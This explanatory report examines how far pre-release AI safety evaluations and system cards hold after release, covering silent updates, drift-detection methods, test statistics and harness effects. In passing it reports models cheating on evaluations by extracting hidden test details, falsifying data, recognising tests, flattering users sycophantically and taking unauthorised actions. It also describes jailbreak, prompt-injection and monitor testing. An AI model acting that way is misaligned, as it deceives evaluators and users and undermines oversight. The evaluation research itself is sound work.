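# Whether pre-release AI safety evaluations stay valid after release, and how buyers rely on them

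## What does a pre-release safety evaluation show?

A pre-release safety evaluation is a test of an AI model, or of a product built around one, completed before public release. Some evaluations measure whether a model could help with something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. Others check whether its protections prevent misuse, or how it behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Developers of the most capable models run dozens of these tests before a release and publish the results in a report called a system card, which governments and companies cite when they buy.

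OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a recent example, published on September 3, 2026, together with the company's flagship model. The card covers the model's refusals of harmful requests, resistance to manipulation, factual errors, tendency to overstep instructions, and abilities in biology, hacking and AI research, as well as the safeguards OpenAI put around it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarizes the card in seven points, mostly comparisons with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One unfavorable point is that OpenAI finds Astra harder to monitor than Sol.

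A system card is the developer's own account, and no common standard sets what it must contain. OpenAI keeps a fuller report on safeguards internal, partly because some details could help attackers. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a report by the US public broadcaster NPR, notes that cards can give little detail about how testers reached their results. Cards also change after publication. During September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark, which had come from a misconfigured test. It also revised parts of the section on behaviour and added appendices on two smaller models and a new agent product.

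### The model and the system around it

Strictly speaking, a model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set by training and turn input into output. Customers use the weights as part of a larger system. The provider adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), connects tools such as a web browser or a code runner, adds filters that scan inputs and outputs, and routes each request to a particular model and setting.

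Two customers using GPT-6 Astra may have rather different systems, because OpenAI's safeguards vary by use, account and programming interface. In higher-risk uses, classifiers read the model's internal activity as it writes and pause the text if harmful content seems to be coming. A fast filter picks out conversations about biology or hacking and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which can block the answer. Accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk get a stricter refusal boundary, while vetted security teams can get a looser one through an access programme called Daybreak. Another monitor checks for actions the user did not authorise, but OpenAI does not apply it to one of its programming interfaces.

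A model's test results can change greatly with its access settings and instructions. OpenAI tested whether Astra would write proof-of-concept exploits, small programs that demonstrate a security flaw. It completed 2.4% of the tasks under standard access and 92% under the Daybreak Blue setting. In simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unauthorised transaction or some other unwanted outcome in 18.8% of cases. That fell to 8.0% when it was given a policy, a few paragraphs long, telling it when to stop and ask the user. The same policy made little difference for Astra (3.4% against 3.0%).

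Developers often leave such layers off during a test to see how the model behaves if the filters miss something. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the generation before Astra, describes such tests for disallowed content and for jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around a model's refusals. The results are probably worse than what ordinary users would see, since the filters would catch some of the failures. The tests don't measure whether the filters work, or what the model does with tools that were left out of the test.

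### Who tests, and with what access

Developers do most pre-release testing themselves. For Astra, OpenAI also brought in Irregular, a security company; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit; Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems; and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). All of them depended on OpenAI for access and time. SecureBio agreed to five business days and got four, according to NPR. Apollo had three days. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

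Access can also come with conditions on publication. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but asks readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though developers supply access and computing credit. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists assessments with no company involvement, including two of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

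A pre-release evaluation takes place before the public has access to a model, but the developer's own staff may already have used it for weeks. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that testing at this point does little to address theft of the weights, misuse by employees, or a model that misbehaves during training. METR considers such testing likely necessary but insufficient by itself.

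### Capabilities, safeguards and behaviour

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model can do at its best. The company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and neither solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that attackers using the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

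Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get harmful help from a system. SecureBio sent a safeguarded version of Astra a set of biology requests, having marked in advance the ones it should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of those, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. OpenAI reports a higher figure for hacking, where Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts and Sol refused 59%. The two results are hard to compare because OpenAI tested the model without the added safeguards and took its prompts from attack programs instructed to beat earlier models. The
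 source of the prompts partly explains Sol's low score.

Behavioural tests look at what a model tends to do without being asked to. Apollo put Astra into a simulated research project on whether AI systems have welfare, and checked whether it would falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo warned against reading much into Astra's low rate because the testing was short and Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

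### What one result claims

Each of these figures describes how one version of a model, in one configuration, performed on a particular set of tasks on a particular date. Each also depends on the scoring method and on the amount of elicitation (the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do). For example, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of Astra, with one set of safeguards switched on, refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had selected over a few days before September 3. A panel of AI models decided which evasive answers counted as refusals. This finding is much narrower than the claim that Astra blocks 83% of dangerous biology requests.

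To get from the narrow statement to the bigger one, a reader has to assume that:

- The public gets the version that the testers had. Apollo worked with a near-final one, and a provider may later change the served system without announcing it.
- The safeguards, tools and access settings match those in the test.
- The testers tried at least as hard as real users will. OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound for this reason. Its own experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, and after 41 hours in total the model had a working attack on the official release of a browser. Irregular had seen nothing comparable against fully hardened targets, though the two teams may draw that line differently.
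- The tasks resemble real use. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises and watched for attacks on outside software projects. These occurred in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.
- The scoring captures what matters. On a set of questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, OpenAI treats 80% as the warning level. Astra scored 63% if a refusal earns no credit and 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer, so the choice of rule decides whether the model crosses the line.
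- The model behaves the same way when it recognises a test.
- Users and attackers go on doing roughly what they did on the day of the test.

Few results meet all of these conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is difficult to make results informative outside the test settings. He also thinks some findings are strong, particularly the evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

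### One model, three scores

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can change when only the scoring differs. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model software tasks that take skilled people from minutes to many hours, then fits a curve to the successes and failures.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it retrieved source code containing the expected answer. METR had to decide how to treat the runs in which Sol cheated.

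| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The spread comes from the suite's long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. If cheating on a long task counts as a failure, the curve bends down early. If it counts as a success, little remains to bend the curve down, and the estimate exceeds the length of the longest tasks in the suite. Discarding the runs leaves several of the most informative tasks with no data. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest at nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

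METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It still judged, from the long-run trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI, that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" in a table could not tell that the conclusion was based on other evidence.

### What zero failures can rule out

A tester might draw 300 prompts at random from the kind of conversation a system will have, and find that the system handles all of them safely. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper bound on p at 95% confidence, which for small p is about 3/n because ln(0.05) is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 prompts the upper bound is about 1%, and at that rate 10 million similar conversations would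 contain about 100,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, but 300 prompts are too few to establish that.

Developers often care about violation rates well below 1%. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and estimated that about 8.6 replies in 100,000 would break its harassment policy. At that rate, ten million replies would contain about 860 violations, but a random test of 300 conversations would find none about 97 times in 100. A tester would need about 35,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

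The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the sample. Apollo ran 20,000 further trials of its data-falsification test with a prompt that explained the harm false labels would do, and Astra falsified nothing. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.015% on the falsification rate for that prompt. The observed rate on an otherwise identical task without the explanation was 0.17%, more than ten times that limit. The trials also need to be independent, because a tester learns much less from 300 rewordings of one question than from 300 different questions.

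The calculation does not hold for deliberate misuse, because attackers search for the rare prompt that works rather than drawing prompts at random. They can then reuse it or pass it on, so a weakness that ordinary users would hit once in a million conversations may work almost every time for an attacker. Attackers also learn from their failures, but repetition alone can eventually succeed. Astra withstood 99.79% of attempts in an OpenAI test of prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in a web page or file to hijack an agent. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be about 88%.

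It is therefore more useful to ask how much work it takes to break a model's safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, the later of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. This is progress, but AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

### Wrong from the start, or out of date

A test result may be a poor guide to the released system's behavior from the start, or it may become one when conditions change. Astra's card contains cases of both. The model scored 100% on one hacking benchmark, but OpenAI suspects that it had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended vulnerability, then broke in using a different, published one that it recalled. In a protein-design test, some interim versions of the model worked out the number of correct answers from a variable name that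 revealed it, and OpenAI has since decided to retire the test. These faults were present when the tests were run, so repeating the same tests every month would only reproduce them.

The agent product that OpenAI added to the card on September 29 is an example of changed conditions. It runs on Astra and is always on. Results from early September may therefore have been sound for the products of that time without showing how the model behaves in this one, and a new test would help.

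Evaluators need to compare a forecast with real use soon after launch to distinguish a poor test from a later change. If the forecast is wrong in the first weeks, the test was probably poor. If it is accurate at first but not later, something has changed. OpenAI could not make this comparison fairly for its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed its forecasting method in the meantime.

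## Is the system being served the one that was tested?

A provider can change almost any part of an AI product after testing it and keep selling it under the same name. The results in the system card may then no longer apply to the product customers use. Customers find this hard to check because the model runs on someone else's computers and they reach it through a chatbot or an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers.

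### What can change after release

The most thorough change a provider can make to a system is to replace its weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its May 2024 launch there, each involving further training.

A provider can also compress its existing weights through quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16. The model then needs less memory and costs less to run, but its outputs shift slightly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, warn that such shifts might unintentionally affect a model's safety.

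Other changes leave the weights alone:

- **System prompt.** Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, recount three incidents that year in which users of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X got a version with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.
- **Filters.** If a provider loosens the classifier that blocks biology questions, more of them get through, although the model is the same one that the testers had.
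- **Retrieval.** Many products look up documents and paste them into the model's input. New documents can lead to new answers.
- **Routing.** A provider can start sending requests to a different model, or send them to a misconfigured server by mistake. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers. At the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and they still went undetected for weeks.

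The same model name can also mean different things in different places. A company's chatbot and API may use different versions, system prompts and filters, and third-party hosts, which serve other companies' models, add more differences. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Together AI serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same weights but doesn't publish the numerical precision it uses. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's AWS Bedrock listed it until September 10, so customers there could keep using it.

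Abraham and Bucknall call a change a silent update if it materially affects what users see and the provider does not publicly disclose it. The definition can include a change to a filter, but it excludes any change the provider announces, even if it replaces the weights.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether an outsider could connect a published safety evaluation to the system that a provider is serving. They wrote 29 questions about version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. They then checked the public record for answers about nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They assessed seven hosts on four separate questions.

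One rater did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and linked every score to evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies, so it is unclear how closely a second rater would have agreed. When all nine companies got zero on a question, the researchers went back through documentation and archived pages to look for a counterexample.

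| What the provider makes public | Providers out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Version or date in its model names | 9 |
| Quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented way to stay on one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| The exact snapshot it evaluated, under a name customers can call | 1 (partly) |
| A way for outsiders to match the served system to the evaluated one | 0 |
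| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 |

The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, although Meta's hosted API was behind a waiting list for part of the study and the rater could not check everything. Six of the seven hosts met three of the four hosting criteria. The criterion they usually missed was disclosing technical details such as quantization, which only Together AI disclosed for each model.

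The middle rows of the table depend on the difference between a snapshot and an alias. A snapshot name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 should always point to the same weights. An alias such as gpt-5 points to whichever snapshot the provider currently chooses. Aliases let customers get improvements without rewriting their software, but a customer who tests an alias in spring may be using a different model by autumn.

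DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat has been available since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. A company that tested deepseek-chat at the start and left its own software alone would have been moved from model to model. It could have found out about the changes from DeepSeek's release notes, but that would not have made its old test results any more useful.

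Even a provider that publishes a lot may not say which version of its product it tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, an earlier flagship model, is forty pages long and gives safety scores for several variants. It calls the tested systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not specify which snapshot produced the scores. OpenAI's usage policies apply to its whole service, so an outsider also cannot tell which revision applied to the tested system.

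Anthropic came closest to showing that the system it serves is the one it tested. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports evaluations of the final released snapshot, which customers can request by a fixed name. Abraham and Bucknall gave only partial credit because some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. That is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those figures don't describe the model that customers get. Customers who request the snapshot by name also have to trust Anthropic that the weights, system prompt and filters are the ones in the card.

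Providers could do more. Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code computed from the deployment's contents that changes if the contents change. It also keeps old deployments available, so an evaluator can record the hash and later request exactly the same package, although Replicate could in principle run something else. A company with a closed model could publish such a code for every system it evaluates without revealing the weights.

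The Scorecard measures what companies disclose, not whether they change their models after release. A company that never changed its models would still score badly if it published nothing about its versions, and OpenAI's high score is no evidence that its models stay the same. Checking whether a company's models have changed requires measuring the served systems, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

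### Early attempts to measure drift

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. Chauvin and colleagues point out that these were openly different versions, so the study doesn't show a silent update, although it is widely cited as evidence that deployed models drift.

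Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, group the study with audits that rely on short-answer or multiple-choice questions and use settings that reduce randomness. Such audits mostly check the model's single most likely answer, but users usually get answers with some randomness, and they ask for long pieces of code or text that a short quiz does not cover.

Randomness causes a further problem, because an unchanged model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found the same version giving a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. Differences between versions need to be clearly larger than that to mean much. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one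 day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspected a silent change in the infrastructure. They may be right, but they had no such baseline, and two answers could easily differ by chance.

### Comparing many answers at once

A buyer cannot reliably find out which model is answering by asking it. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family and developer, but gave reliable information about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. When a system prompt told other companies' models that they were Meta's Llama, most attempts to identify them by asking also failed.

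Gao and colleagues compare large sets of answers instead. They collect one set from the API and another from a reference, either a copy of the model they trust or the same API at an earlier date. Then they count how many positions in two answers contain the same token (a word or piece of a word), and calculate

distance = similarity within the API's answers + similarity within the reference answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets,

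where each similarity is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose that two answers from the API match in 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the reference. If an API answer and a reference answer also match in 12, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match in only 9, it is 6. To judge whether 6 is more than luck would produce, the researchers work out how large the distance gets when both sets come from the same model.

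In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the method had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantization or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that some providers add to text). In summer 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves one model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. The difference was sometimes large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, was. Endpoints from Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.

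The method is weaker against small changes. When Cai and colleagues tried it on smaller models compressed to 8 bits, it detected the compression less than 20% of the time, often at about its false-alarm rate. Classifiers trained to recognise the style of a compressed model also did no better than chance. A provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a newer method for that case. It uses a small first round of queries to estimate how many more an audit will need, then estimates what share of requests go to a different model.

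### Looking at token probabilities

Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, known as log probabilities. These contain much more information than the token the model picks, since a change in the weights that is far too small to change the text will still shift them.

The 2025 method of Chauvin and colleagues sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in return. It repeats the request, averages the log probability of each token, and compares the averages from two periods. It uses averages because the log probabilities vary between requests even when the model is unchanged, partly because a server processes several customers' requests together. In laboratory tests, the method could detect one additional training step. At GPT-4.1 prices, checking an endpoint every hour would cost about 14 cents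 a year, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues.

The researchers used it to watch 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They reported a change only when the difference between two successive days was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average difference for that endpoint. Even so, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, where a customer might think stability was easiest to guarantee. They found none at 19 OpenAI endpoints.

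Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Their 2026 method gets round this by watching the tokens alone. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. If the model's scores for the two tokens differ by d, the one with the higher score comes out with probability

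1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)),

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. When d is 0, each token appears half the time. If a small change in the weights moves d to 0.01 and T is 0.001, the favoured token appears 99.995% of the time, and the change is easy to see. On an ordinary prompt, where d might start at 1, the model would give the same token before and after.

To find prompts that can produce more than one answer even at the lowest temperature, the method mostly tries random ones. It sends each candidate three times at that temperature and keeps those whose answers differ. On most of the commercial APIs the researchers tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They report that the method performs about as well as those that use log probabilities, and costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses text alone.

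### What a detected change leaves open

These methods can detect a change but can't identify what changed. Chauvin and colleagues could not tell a new model from new hardware or software. When they asked providers about some of the suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One of the 37 suspected changes, at a provider called Chutes, was probably a superficial change in how the system splits text into tokens.

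A statistical difference also doesn't imply a difference in safety. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with accuracy on a set of programming problems and found only a moderate correlation (R² = 0.39). Some pairs of endpoints produced very differently worded output but were about equally accurate. None of these studies checked whether the changed endpoints refused fewer harmful requests. Safety can also change without a measured difference. For example, a provider could remove a filter that applies only to questions about weapons, and the reply to the letter "x" would stay the same.

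Outsiders also have no copy of the tested version of a closed model. Gao and colleagues could compare endpoints with weights that Meta had published, but outsiders can only compare GPT-6 Astra's answers today with those they collected earlier. If the model OpenAI served on the first day already differed from the one it tested, these comparisons would not reveal the difference.

A dishonest provider might also recognise the audit's requests and send them to the right model. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can certify what software is running inside them. These could give customers proof that a particular model produced an answer, but the provider has to install the hardware and agree to use it. The certificate would also have to cover the system prompt and filters to show that a product matches the system described in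 its system card.

Detection methods are most useful as an inexpensive way to decide when to run slower tests of behaviour. They might have helped in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas. The researchers tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in early October 2025 and compared the results with mid-August results from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark. The balance between good and bad behaviour had completely reversed under the same model name. A difference in how the two tests were run could explain this, but GPT-4o hardly changed in the same comparison, so an update to ChatGPT-5 is more likely. However, nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it without log probabilities or undecided prompts recorded in August. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at OpenAI, but they could monitor only models that returned log probabilities, such as the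 GPT-4.1 series, so their finding doesn't rule out an update to ChatGPT-5.

### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented case of a served model changing for the worse, because the company published an account of it. OpenAI began sending the update to ChatGPT users on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

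OpenAI had tested the update on its standard sets of questions about mathematics, programming, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations, which could block a release, mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and the small number of users who got the update seemed to like it.

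No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the process. Some of the expert testers who talked with the model before launch thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and others were more worried about its tone. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

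The cause was probably a combination of changes that had each looked like an improvement. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The A/B test had a similar weakness because it used users' ratings and preferences to judge a model that had been trained to produce answers that pleased users too much.

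By Sunday, early use and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, ChatGPT users had gone from the old model to the new one, then to the new one with different instructions, and then back to the old one, all under the name GPT-4o.

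It is debatable whether this was a silent update. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, and it admits that its release notes had too little information. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations, and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. But knowing that a model has changed is useful mainly to someone who can test for the right problem. A customer told of this update on the first day would have learned little about the sycophancy, because OpenAI had not measured it.

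### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Retesting a changed model also gives a clear answer only if there are enough runs. In spring 2026, AISI, the UK institute that tested Astra, evaluated two checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during development) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One of AISI's tests, called The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, and the model starts with access to it.

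AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April, reports that the earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had completed it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint completed it 6 times in 10. AISI concluded that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what it can do.

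The success rate doubled, but with so few attempts this could be luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two checkpoints were equally capable. Under that assumption, the 9 successes could fall among the 20 attempts in 167,960 equally likely ways. In 62,120 of these, one checkpoint would get three successes or fewer and the other six or more. The probability is therefore 62,120 / 167,960, or about 0.37. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05 before they rule out chance.

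The newer checkpoint may still be better. It also completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never did. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, an exact test combining both simulations gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is stronger evidence but still not conclusive. AISI would need roughly 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60% on The Last Ones alone, and a single attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

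## Can a result go out of date when the provider changes nothing?

The results in a system card can go out of date even if the provider keeps the snapshot, its system prompt and its filters exactly as they were on release day. The results also depend on the software around the model, the people who use it and the tricks attackers have learned, and the provider controls only some of these.

### The same model in two harnesses

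A better scaffold, or harness, mainly undermines capability results, because it can let a model do things it failed to do in the test. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large the effect can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score compares how efficiently the model and human testers play.

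ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses, both published on September 3, 2026. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The other, the provider adapter, uses features of OpenAI's API to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary (compaction).

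| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other. Reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts, made a big difference in the standard harness and almost none in the adapter. The better result cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the other.

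Both results date from the same day, so ageing does not explain the gap between them. But the better harness for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came later. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff investigated Sol's poor results after its release and found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves as the history grew. When staff switched on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

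Many reports also misleadingly compared scores from the two harnesses, setting Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch, after TNW made the same mistake in its own coverage.

### What the gap means for tests of dangerous capabilities

OpenAI recommends both ARC-AGI-3 settings to developers who use its API, so a customer could have beaten the official result by following its advice. A low score on a hacking or biology test may likewise reflect the test configuration. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes this argument about any capability claim that omits how the model's capability was elicited.

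This doesn't mean that Astra's hacking scores are 37 points too low. ARC Prize keeps its standard harness minimal so that it can compare companies fairly, whereas people who test for dangerous capabilities usually try to get the most out of a model, so they have less to gain from a better harness. The games also reward remembering what earlier moves revealed, so a harness that doesn't keep that information lowers the score.

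METR found no such jump when it compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their models. When METR resampled its data many times, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR notes that people mostly use these products interactively, while its tasks leave the model to work alone.

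Comparisons between models might last longer than their scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an evaluation of 33 scaffolds in which scores shifted but the ranking of models stayed stable. However, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that rankings changed substantially on most of the benchmarks they analysed, and that some scaffolds helped one model while hurting another. Until somebody resolves this disagreement, a buyer should not assume that a model described as "slightly more capable than the last model" will still be so in a new scaffold.

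### How much later effort has added

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews early techniques for improving a model after its main training, such as tools, better prompts and programs that pick the best of many answers. It compares them by estimating how much extra training would have had the same effect. If a model trained with computing power C performs as well with a technique as a model trained with C′ does without it, the technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

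One example was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on several benchmarks. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically used less than 1% as much computing power as the original training. These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from other papers, which may have used flattering benchmarks. A large gain can also mean that more training barely helps on that benchmark.

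More recent studies have measured the same model under different conditions. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of hacking skills, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 11.0% to 19.2% when its spending limit rose from $5 to $10 per task.

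AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a larger effect on its own hacking tasks. One recent model's time horizon at an 80% success rate rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours when the token budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million. A determined attacker could afford the larger budget, since runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. About 8% of the tasks in that study were solved only after the budget passed 10 million tokens.

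The gains are much smaller in some fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than usual.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
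| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

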